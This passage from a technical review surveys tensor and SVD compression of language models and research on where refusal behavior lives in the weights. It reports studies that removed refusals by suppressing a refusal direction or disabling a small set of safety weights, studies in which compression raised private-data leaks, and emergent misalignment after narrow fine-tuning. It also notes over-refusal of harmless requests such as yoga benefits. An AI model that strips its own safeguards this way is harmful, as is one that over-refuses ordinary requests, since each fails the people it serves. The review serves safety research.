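The repair helped most on its own training text. With all matrices in the six blocks compressed, it reversed half of the rise in perplexity on that text, which came from Wikipedia, and about a quarter of the rise on web text. Compression had lowered average accuracy on five reasoning tests from 56.2% to 45.7%, and the repair raised it only to 46.1%.

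Zagitov and colleagues also compared the residual stream before and after compression. At the last compressed block, the activation vectors had turned by an average of 40 degrees and shrunk to 64% of their original length. After retraining, their length recovered to 71%, but the angle grew to 44 degrees. The retrained model nevertheless predicted text better, so retraining seems to have compensated for the damage in a new way instead of undoing it.

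Performance fell on all five tests, but unevenly. Accuracy fell by only 4 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. It fell by 13.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, to just above the 25% expected from guessing. Truncation therefore did general damage that affected some abilities more than others, and a behavior that disappears after truncation may just have been one of the more fragile ones.

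Compressing LLaMA 2 7B one layer at a time caused huge jumps in perplexity for the first attention layer and the first two feed-forward layers. Truncating some early layers did more damage than removing them. These early-layer results agree with Tomut and colleagues' profile. The late-layer results agree less well, because tensor trains did increasing damage in feed-forward layers toward the end of the model, where compression had appeared safest in the MMLU profile.

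The tensor train compressed the model severely, storing each 45-million-weight feed-forward matrix in about 113,000 numbers, roughly the space of an ordinary rank-7 approximation. Tomut and colleagues, by contrast, never recommend going below a tenth of a layer's size. The study therefore doesn't rule out milder tensor compression, nor does it test thorough healing, as its researchers acknowledge.

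Compression experiments allow a fair comparison between tensor networks and other methods at the same overall saving. At a saving of about 17% on GPT-J, using ordinary SVDs for the feed-forward matrices raised perplexity from 11.7 to about 19, while the versions with tensor trains exceeded 28. Simple rounding to four or eight bits caused no perceptible loss over a similar range. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, a joint Tucker decomposition of the experts also did much worse than a method that builds the experts' matrices from a shared set.

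### Why a small total error can do large damage

Zagitov and colleagues explain these failures with a theory in two parts. It starts from the difference between the Frobenius norm, which tensor truncation tries to keep small, and the operator norm. If E is the error matrix and r is its rank, then:

‖E‖₂ ≤ ‖E‖_F ≤ √r · ‖E‖₂

The operator norm, ‖E‖₂, is the largest change the error E can make to the layer's output for an input of length one. Suppose the Frobenius norm of E is 1. If the error spreads evenly over 4,096 directions, the output changes by at most 1/64 for any such input. If the error lies in a single direction, the output changes by 1 for an input in that direction, so the layer may handle one kind of input completely differently.

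An ordinary truncated SVD minimizes the error in both the Frobenius norm and the operator norm. Tensor methods lose this guarantee because they rearrange the matrix's entries before truncating, which preserves the Frobenius norm but not the operator norm. For example, truncating the 4 by 4 layer I + 0.2uuᵀ drops three singular values of 0.1 at the bond, but changes the layer's response to u by 0.15, which is more than any of the dropped values.

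The mismatch can be much larger in big matrices. According to Zagitov and colleagues, the operator norm of an m by n matrix divided by the corresponding norm of its tensor form ranges from 1 to the square root of the smaller dimension, which is 64 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The lower limit doesn't hold for an MPO, which pairs row digits with column digits. For example, the 4 by 4 identity has an operator norm of 1 but a singular value of 2 at its bond. So the size of a term at a bond can understate or overstate its effect on the layer.

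The other part of the theory concerns how slowly singular values shrink. Suppose the i-th value is proportional to i^(−α). When α is below ½, the many small values together outweigh the few large ones, and their total grows with the layer's width N. Zagitov and colleagues derive an upper bound on the ratio of a tensor truncation's operator-norm error to the smallest error possible at the same rank. This bound grows in proportion to N^(½−α).

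Fits of α to rearranged expert weights from four layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B gave 24 values, all below ½, ranging from 0.025 to 0.40. At α = 0.05, the spectrum is so flat that the larger half of the singular values holds only about 54% of the squared total, which leaves no natural point to truncate. Doubling the width at this α raises the bound by 37%.

The argument could explain the failures, but it doesn't prove what caused them. An upper bound allows large errors but doesn't show that they happen. The researchers also note that their bounds aren't tight and that other types of layer may have different spectra. In addition, the bound applies to the rearranged matrix, whose operator norm can differ from the layer's.

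LLaMA 2 7B contains a "super weight", a single weight whose removal can raise a model's perplexity by several orders of magnitude. It contributes almost nothing to the Frobenius norm of its matrix, and Zagitov and colleagues found that an SVD had to keep at least 1,500 terms to restore it. It is in the last matrix of an early MLP, the kind of matrix that Tomut and colleagues advise against compressing.

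Super weights are only part of the explanation. In a later layer without a super weight, the SVD recovered many of the entries that mattered most for the layer's activations only when it kept nearly all its terms. Storing a few dozen important entries per matrix exactly, and truncating the rest, helped GPT-J substantially but made almost no difference to LLaMA 2.

### Can the small terms hold a behavior?

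The best evidence that truncation can be selective comes from ordinary SVD. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, removed the smaller terms from chosen weight matrices of trained language models and often improved the models' performance without retraining. They call the method LASER (layer-selective rank reduction).

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) locates the gains mainly in the MLP matrices of fairly deep layers. In many of the cases that truncation with LASER corrected, the full model had predicted a generic word, such as one that often follows "in". One interpretation is that the small terms contained a response that masked the correct one.

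This is close to the effect that the censorship claim depends on, with a refusal in place of the generic word. But Sharma and colleagues found the useful cuts by searching over layers, matrices and ranks for the combination that scored best on each task. The size of the terms determined only the order in which they were removed. When Zagitov and colleagues applied the same kind of truncation across a range of GPT-J's blocks to reduce its size, they saved about 14% of the space and perplexity rose by 8 points.

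*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives a reason to expect that fine-tuned behaviors in particular lie among the small terms. It compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with those of random matrices, which fall within a predictable band. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, the band runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times a typical value. Singular values outside the band suggest that training has left structure there.

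Several MLP matrices had singular values both above and below the band. The corresponding directions lined up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, whereas directions inside the band mostly did not. As Pythia trained, the directions with the largest singular values aligned with the data within the first thousand steps, and those with the smallest did so only much later. The researchers then removed groups of singular values. Removing the smallest ones did little damage before task-specific fine-tuning but significantly reduced performance afterward.

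Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these small terms, and warn that truncating an aligned model may destroy its alignment. If they are right, truncation could well remove a trained refusal, but it could equally damage the ability to follow instructions. Their warning is an extrapolation, since their experiment used fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks, not refusal.

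### Effects on refusals, privacy and fairness

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) directly measured safety-related behavior in compressed models. They compressed the base version of LLaMA-2 13B, which has no chat training, with an ordinary SVD and with two methods that also account for how much each component matters.

The compressed models did worse on ethical judgments, with accuracy falling by up to 40% when the prompt contained no examples. Two of the three methods also made income predictions less fair across groups. The models often became more resistant to deliberately altered inputs, although a model that is less accurate on ordinary inputs has less accuracy to lose.

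The largest change was in how well the models protected personal data. The researchers put details such as phone numbers into a conversation and later asked for them. With no examples in the prompt, the original model disclosed the details 5.7% of the time, while the compressed versions disclosed them between 26% and 57% of the time.

Asante and colleagues explain this with a short argument about refusal. Suppose a particular direction v in a layer's output triggers a refusal. One can write it in terms of the singular directions of the weight matrix:

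v = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ

If truncation keeps only the first k directions, the layer can no longer produce the rest of v, whose squared length is λₖ₊₁² + … + λᵣ². Dropping more terms can weaken the refusal signal further. The algebra is correct, but it applies equally to directions for French or arithmetic. It would imply a selective loss of refusal only if refusal depended unusually heavily on the small terms, which the researchers did not measure.

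Their own data also suggest that lost refusals explain only part of the increase in leaks. When the prompt included examples of refusing, the original model refused 49.3% of requests and leaked data in 3.3%. A version that kept 70% of the sum of the singular values refused almost as often, at 49.0%, but leaked data in 23.6%. The extra leaks replaced responses that had been neither refusals nor leaks. Under another compression method, refusals in the same test fell to 9% or lower, so the effect depends heavily on the method of choosing which terms to drop.

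Other forms of compression show similarly irregular effects. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that quantization can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that the effect doesn't grow steadily with the amount of compression. Average scores can hide such changes. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), earlier researchers found that between 5% and 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong under quantization, even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

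Given these results, a drop in refusals after compression is unsurprising, so a matched control is essential. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one for models that process images as well as text. The researchers identified 30 components that seemed critical for safety and removed them from a model already pruned by half. The model then gave genuine refusals 32.5% of the time, which was not detectably different from the 32.6% after removing random components.

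### Healing as a rival explanation

Asante and colleagues' tests of uncompressed models suggest how much healing alone can change refusals. When they asked LLaMA-2 7B Chat to complete email addresses from a collection of real emails, it refused 77% of the time. After fine-tuning on math problems, without truncation, the refusal rate fell to 34%. Tomut and colleagues healed their model partly on Alpaca, a dataset that weakened refusals in an earlier experiment.

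In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) show how completely the healing data can determine the outcome. They removed whole blocks from four small chat models, a cruder operation than truncation. This pruning lowered the models' refusal rates on unsafe requests from 66–97% to 29–51%. The researchers then healed the pruned models on different data mixtures, with answers written by each model's unpruned original.

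For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one mixture contained equal shares of six kinds of data, including examples of refusals. Another, chosen by an automatic planner, left out the refusals.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 51% |
| Pruned, healed with refusal data | 59% |
| Pruned, healed without refusal data | 6% |

Both healed models started from the same pruned weights, and the researchers trained the same parts of each. Pruning had not removed the habit of refusing harmless questions, though the last row alone might suggest it had. The same pruned model readily showed the habit again after different training (second-to-last row). The model in the last row had also become less cautious in general, refusing only 50% of unsafe requests, compared with 97% for the original.

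Skipping the healing doesn't solve the problem. A badly damaged model may fail to refuse because it can no longer write a coherent answer. The vision-language study therefore sorted responses into genuine refusals, incoherent answers and coherent harmful answers. A test that only searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count both kinds of answer as lost refusals.

To separate the effects of truncation and healing, a developer needs at least four versions of the model: the original, one that is only truncated, one that is only healed, and one that is truncated and then healed. Both healed versions should get the same data and the same amount of training. If refusals fall from 90% to 30% with both steps and to 32% with healing alone, truncation contributed almost nothing. If they fall to 30% only when truncation comes first, truncation matters, but the developer still has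 to show that this particular truncation was necessary. That requires a fifth version, with an equally large truncation elsewhere in the model followed by the same healing.

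## Experiments on where refusals sit in the weights

Some researchers look directly for the part of a model that produces refusals, instead of compressing the model and then checking what it lost. Their studies give the most direct evidence on whether refusal is concentrated enough to isolate, although all of them worked with activations or ordinary matrices, not tensor networks.

### A direction in the activations

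The best-known result concerns activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's residual stream that strongly affects whether it refuses. Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

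The result shows that refusal passes through a single direction in the residual stream, but it doesn't locate refusal in the weights. Dozens of matrices can write to the same direction, so the signal could come from a few matrices or from nearly all of them.

Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models in which every direction strengthens refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions in which no coefficient is negative. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, so the refusal signal is still low-dimensional compared with the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions.

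Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness in the user's instruction and another for refusal in the tokens just after it. A model can stop refusing a request while still representing it internally as harmful, so removing a refusal may remove only the last step.

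*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including responses to hate speech, to incomplete questions and to tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for any two kinds typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Strengthening any of the 11 directions still had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to particular kinds.

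The similar effects on behavior are better evidence of a common core than the cosines, which are weak evidence on their own. Each direction runs from the average activation on ordinary prompts to the average on one kind of refused prompt, and 10 of the 11 directions use the same ordinary prompts. Two unrelated kinds of refusal could have directions with a cosine of 0.5 just because both directions start from the same point. This happens if the three averages are equally far apart, because they then form an equilateral triangle, whose sides meet at 60 degrees.

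Suppressing a direction had less uniform effects than strengthening one. After Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. None of the 11 categories isolates politically censored topics, so it remains open whether a direction found with requests about crime would account for a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

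### Sparse regions of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 by how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They found that about 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. They repeated the search with rank-one pieces of each matrix, which they call ranks, and found the same for about 2.5% of these. With the selected parts disabled, the models went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering more than 90%.

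This is the strongest early evidence for concentration, but the evidence for specificity is less clear. The 7B model averaged 58% on six general tests before editing, and Wei and colleagues treated anything above 50% as reasonable. Guessing would give about 37.5%, so a model could lose almost 40% of its advantage over guessing and still meet that threshold. Some rank-level edits did better, including one that kept average accuracy at 58% while the model answered 71% of harmful requests under standard conditions. The researchers identified refusals by typical phrases, so an incoherent reply would have counted as an answer.

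The parts that mattered most for refusing also mattered for ordinary tasks. Disabling just the most important of a matrix's 4,096 ranks lowered average accuracy to 38%, about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues could separate refusal from general ability only by excluding the parts that ordinary tasks also needed. The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers.

Their ranks also differ from the terms of a weight matrix's own SVD. The researchers passed example refusals through each layer and took the SVD of the layer's outputs, so the order of the ranks reflects what the layer does during a refusal. An SVD or TT-SVD of the weights doesn't use this information. When they dropped the ranks that mattered least for refusals, the 7B model became slightly better at resisting one kind of manipulation. This is unsurprising because the method keeps whatever refusals use most,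 but a developer hoping to remove refusals by truncation would want the opposite result.

Two further tests show that many parts of the model carried information about harm but contributed little to refusals, so finding this information is not enough to locate refusals. More than half of the attention heads carried enough information to tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Disabling the most informative heads affected refusals less than disabling the weights selected by the main method, at the same loss of general accuracy.

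In the other test, Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions, to see whether this would preserve refusals. The fine-tuned model answered 94% of harmful requests with no weights frozen, and still answered 89% with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Changes elsewhere in the network could undo the refusals, much as Hase and colleagues could rewrite a fact in layers that causal tracing had not identified.

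### Transplanting weights from an aligned model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) reversed the procedure in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, adding refusal to models that lacked it. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained for safety and one not, and copied selected weight matrices from the safety-trained model into the other. One pair consisted of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small relative of R1, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to be safer.

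For this pair, the researchers collected 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that the safer model refused and the original answered. The original therefore starts at zero refusals in both columns of the table, and a complete transplant would raise both to 100.

| Matrices copied from the safer model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
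| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half | 44 | 7 |
| MLP matrices in layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

Copying the MLPs also restored more refusals than copying attention in the second pair, which used Llama 3.1 8B. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on MLP weights. But the comparison does not account for size. In the DeepSeek model, the MLPs hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, and copying them restored between seven and eight times as many refusals. Copying equal numbers of weights from each could show whether MLPs matter more per weight. Copying the MLPs also brought in the unwanted refusals of harmless requests, so the transplant was not very specific.

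The researchers ran six searches, one for each combination of two model pairs and three sets of 30 harmful requests. In each search, they added MLP blocks one at a time, each time picking the block that restored the most refusals. They added layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, and size can't explain this result because every block had four layers.

The consistency is striking, but the margins were small. In the DeepSeek pair, layers 8 to 11 restored 7, 3 and 10 refusals on the three sets, compared with 6, 3 and 9 for the next-best block. In the Llama pair, they restored only 2, 0 and 1. Two of the six searches were ties, which the researchers broke by counting other safe answers. The evidence supports a modest peak in these layers, but it doesn't show that a compact site produces most refusals.

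The blocks also depended on one another. On the 100 harmful requests, layers 8 to 11 alone restored 13 refusals and layers 16 to 19 alone restored at most 7, but together they restored 29. Adding layers sometimes reduced the number of refusals restored. On one of the smaller sets, layer 8 alone restored 6 and layer 9 alone restored 5, but together they restored only 2. In the larger test, six of the seven blocks restored 64 refusals, and adding the seventh lowered the total to 61.

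With interactions this strong, a block's contribution to the behavior depends on which other blocks are present. The same could be true of smaller pieces. Any method that ranks pieces separately and then removes several at once, as truncation does, could therefore have effects that the ranking does not predict.

A transplant shows that certain matrices are enough to bring back some refusals, but not that the safer model needs them to refuse. If they were removed from that model, other matrices might still produce the same refusals. The smallest unit that Zong and colleagues moved was the MLP of one layer, which contains about 200 million weights in the DeepSeek model, so their experiment can't identify terms within a matrix.

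Other layers can also support refusal. Wang and colleagues placed low-rank updates in layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of Gemma-2-9B, which made the model refuse almost every harmful request.

### Evidence that the safety update is separate

Several studies examine whether safety training changes a model's weights along directions that its other abilities don't use. If it does, the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning should be cleanly separable from what supports those other abilities.

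Mou, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) that training with adapters can keep safety behavior largely separate from a model's other abilities. An adapter is a low-rank matrix that developers train and add to a weight matrix while leaving the original weights unchanged. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on examples of refusals, the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 40% to 8%, while the model's math score fell only from 71.2 to 70.2. Training all the weights on the same examples stopped nearly every jailbreak but lowered the math score to 60.4.

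To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The highest cosine similarities were typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full training. They conclude that adapters place safety in a nearly separate subspace.

A cosine below 0.1 is close to chance, since the highest value across so many comparisons of random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be around 0.06. The result therefore shows that the adapter avoided the matrix's eight strongest directions, but not that it found a place reserved for safety among the thousands of others. Adapters for finance and programming are a better control, and they overlapped more with the original directions and damaged general performance more than the safety adapter did.

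Mou and colleagues found that the number of sizable singular values in an update equaled the rank they had chosen for the adapter. An update can't have more than that, whatever the adapter learns, so the low rank of these updates is not a discovery about refusal either.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for separation. They again used adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks, then computed the fine-tuning difference. They kept only the part of that difference that lay in a low-rank subspace they had derived from the model's activations while it refused harmful requests.

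| Version of the model | Refusals on a jailbreak test | Reasoning (BBH) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| With the whole difference added | 91% | 31.4 | 45.8 |
| With only the selected part added | 92% | 68.2 | 82.4 |

The selected part kept the entire safety gain and caused almost none of the damage. The whole difference already had low rank because it came from an adapter, so the choice of directions must have mattered as well as their number. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with randomly dropping entries of the difference, which did little to prevent the loss of reasoning. A random subspace of the same rank would have been a closer control.

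### Evidence that it is entangled with general learning

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, after four kinds of test on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the SVD of the difference. If the leading directions of this difference were specific to safety, later training on harmful data should interact with them more than training on harmless data would.

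The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on math problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, and measured what share of each update lay along the leading directions. This share did not differ between harmful and useful updates, and it was no larger than the share along random directions. The leading directions still had an unusually strong effect on behavior. The table shows the results of keeping only part of an update from the mixed data. Another model rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5.

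| Part of the update kept | Qwen 1.5B: math | Qwen 1.5B: harmfulness | Qwen 7B: math | Qwen 7B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Along the leading half of the alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 | 75% | 1.60 |
| Along a random half of the alignment directions | 53% | 1.63 | 76% | 1.46 |
| Along directions from a random matrix | 52% | 1.68 | 75% | 1.48 |
| All of it | 60% | 2.16 | 81% | 1.96 |

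In the smaller model, the leading directions increased both math ability and harmfulness more than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any training is effective along these directions. The larger model fits this account less well, because its leading directions raised harmfulness nearly twice as much as random ones did but improved math no more than they did. This may indicate partial specificity, although differences this small on a five-point scale could be noise.

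Removing the leading directions from the mixed update reduced both harmfulness and math ability. The researchers also measured how much the leading directions of different updates overlapped. In the aligned models they examined, the overlap was largest between harmful training and math training. If safety had its own subspace, the largest overlap should have been between alignment and harmful training, since they push the same behavior in opposite ways.

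Their last test compared activations. Harmful and harmless prompts activated broadly the same main directions, and two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled the harmless set. This doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues, because two groups of activations can vary in all the same ways and still be separated along one minor direction. Comparing main directions would miss that separation, but subtracting one group's average activation from the other's would reveal it.

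The disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is partly due to how each group chose its directions. Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest terms of the difference, while Zhou and colleagues selected directions based on the model's activity during refusals. The largest terms may not be specific to refusal, and a more careful selection may still find a part that is.

Ponkshe and colleagues also did not run the most direct test, which is to remove the leading terms of the difference from the aligned model and count the remaining refusals. Their results are strong evidence that size alone can't identify safety-related terms, but weaker evidence that no separable part exists.

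### Repeated opening words

The degree of concentration may depend partly on how developers write their training examples. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces low-dimensional refusal to stock openings such as "I'm sorry". When a model learns to begin a refusal with token r, the gradient of the training loss at the last layer is:

g = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … − wᵣ

Here each p is the probability the model gave to a token, and each w is that token's vector at the output. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, wᵣ is the same in every example. As long as the other terms don't vary too much, all the examples push the model in nearly the same direction.

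Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. A matrix with singular values 4 and 2 has rank 2 but a stable rank of 20/16 = 1.25. For a table that records the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 4 if they are split evenly among four tokens.

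The weight changes could become concentrated too. If the error vectors in a training step are nearly parallel, their outer products with the inputs sum to a nearly rank-one matrix, even when the requests vary widely.

Labunets found that the activation changes associated with refusal in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across 60 harmful requests per dataset. Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, and compared the versions once each refused about 60% of the time. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank and made suppressing a single direction less effective at changing refusals.

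OLMo's developers also released versions of the model from several stages of training. By Labunets's method, the pretrained version had no effective refusal direction, but one was present after the first stage of fine-tuning and stayed nearly the same afterward. So, at least in OLMo, the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning is a sensible place to look for refusal.

These experiments used one small model and measured activations, so they don't establish the rank of the weight changes. They do suggest that how concentrated refusal is can vary. A model that learned political refusals from one stock sentence might store them very differently from a model that learned varied evasions, so a result for one might not hold for the other.

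### Fine-tuned behaviors other than refusal

Small changes to the weights can also have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow but harmful material starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance or sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. The three models shifted by similar amounts toward the same set of misaligned answers, although all of these came from the medical model. Their behavior was therefore similar, but different changes to the weights could have produced it.

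*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports producing emergent misalignment with a single adapter as well as with a full set. An adapter can be as small as rank one, and any behavior that a single rank-one adapter installs is concentrated by construction. Such an experiment can show how small a change can produce a behavior, but ordinary fine-tuning may spread the same behavior over many matrices.

A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in the length of the training answers. Like the opening words of refusals, answer length was a superficial feature of the training data that had affected an apparent finding about the model. After equalizing the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

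### Differences and finished weights

These studies differ in what the researchers had to know in advance, which affects how strongly they support a method that decomposes only a finished model.

| Study | Needed in addition to the finished weights | Result on location |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | One direction in the activations |
| Wei and colleagues | Example refusals and ordinary answers | About 3% of weights or 2.5% of ranks |
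| Zong and colleagues | The weights of a model without safety training | Mainly MLPs, with a modest peak in layers 8–11 |
| Mou and colleagues | The weights before safety training | An update that avoids the eight strongest directions |
| Zhou and colleagues | The weights before safety training and example refusals | A low-rank part of the update |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | The weights of the base model | No leading directions specific to safety |

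Researchers who have a model's weights from before and after training can subtract one set from the other to get the exact change that training made. The final weights alone don't determine that change, and even a rank-one change may not match any term in their SVD.

Arditi et al. and Wei et al. worked without an earlier version of the model, but they used examples of the behavior to decide where to look. Wei et al. come closest to showing that a refusal can be isolated in a finished model's weights. Their result depends on comparing refusals with ordinary answers, a step that TT-SVD doesn't include.

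None of these studies used an MPO, and a low-rank change to an ordinary matrix needn't have a low bond dimension. Applying the results to an MPO would require measuring how a refusal-related change is distributed over the bond terms and, for comparison, over an equally large set of ordinary SVD terms.

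## Weight decompositions trained to find separate mechanisms

Truncation ranks the pieces of a matrix by size, but the refusal experiments suggest that size is a poor guide to what a piece does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues instead train the decomposition so that each piece matters for as few inputs as possible. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

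### How VPD splits a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

As in an SVD, each subcomponent reads along its v and writes along its u, but the directions needn't be perpendicular and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix's rank. The main experiment used 3,072 subcomponents for a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, whose rank is at most 768. The subcomponents and the remainder Δ add up to the original weights, and a penalty keeps Δ small.

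Training repeats five steps on batches of text:

1. Run the original model and record its activations and predictions.
2. Feed the activations to a second network, which gives each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there should not change the model's output. A value of 1 means that it has to stay.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its causal importance and 1. Important subcomponents stay intact, while unimportant ones can shrink by any amount.
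4. Run the model with these altered weights and measure how much its predictions change.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce this change, while also penalizing high importances.

Some of the multipliers in step 3 are random. Others are adversarial, meaning an optimizer picks the most damaging values in the allowed range.

Adversarial ablation matters when two subcomponents cancel each other. Suppose one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removes all the unimportant subcomponents together could label both unimportant. But removing only one shifts the output by 5, which adversarial ablation detects, so VPD has to count both as important.

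The same requirement rules out a lookup table, in which each training sentence has its own piece that reproduces the model's output on that sentence alone. Such a decomposition would give perfect results when only one piece was used at a time, but it would reveal nothing about the model. It would fail under VPD because the pieces would interfere with one another whenever an ablation left several partly switched on.

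Overlapping features require a further penalty. The earlier layer W = 1.5I is built from three features 120 degrees apart. Suppose later layers depend only on which feature is strongest. One exact decomposition has three terms, one per feature. Another has two perpendicular terms, like an SVD. One perpendicular term is enough for f₁, and the other is enough for both f₂, which gives it a positive input, and f₃, which gives it a negative one. Both decompositions need only one term for any single feature, so counting important terms can't distinguish them.

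VPD therefore penalizes terms more heavily if they matter often. Leaving out constant factors, the penalty for a term that is fully important s times is s·log₂(1 + s). If each feature occurs 50 times, the total penalty is 851 for the three terms and 949 for the two terms, which favors one term per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in real decompositions, where a single subcomponent sometimes served two unrelated computations depending on the sign of its input.

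VPD has two predecessors, both from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced splitting a network into parts that add up to its weights, with few of them active on any input. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the computation this takes by using rank-one parts and random ablations. Both were tested mainly on toy models. VPD added the adversarial ablations and the penalty on frequent use.

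### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 of these were important at each token, or between eight and nine per matrix.

The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 using all the subcomponents and no remainder, and 2.94 using only the important subcomponents at each token. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the omitted pieces still contribute noticeably to its performance.

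Robustness to adversarial ablation was limited. The altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 optimization steps and by 40 nats after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, though they don't know how much is enough. Each unused piece adds a little noise, which normally averages out, but an optimizer can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction.

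For comparison, the researchers trained transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using a large set of features that are rarely active. With each method's usual training, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active pieces. That advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is. One set of transcoders then raised the loss by 0.23, against 0.42 for VPD. But when earlier layers passed on their errors, which did not happen during the transcoders' training, transcoders of this kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

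To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, then asked the model to pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 were ignored.

However, the decomposition is not unique. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training, so the runs agreed far more than chance but often found different subcomponents. A claim that a particular subcomponent stores a behavior should therefore hold across several runs. VPD does avoid one source of ambiguity in an MPO, the order of the hidden neurons, because reordering them leaves every rank-one subcomponent rank one.

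Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produced that behavior across several heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing other query subcomponents made almost no difference.

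### A pronoun and a bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with adversarial ablations and once without.

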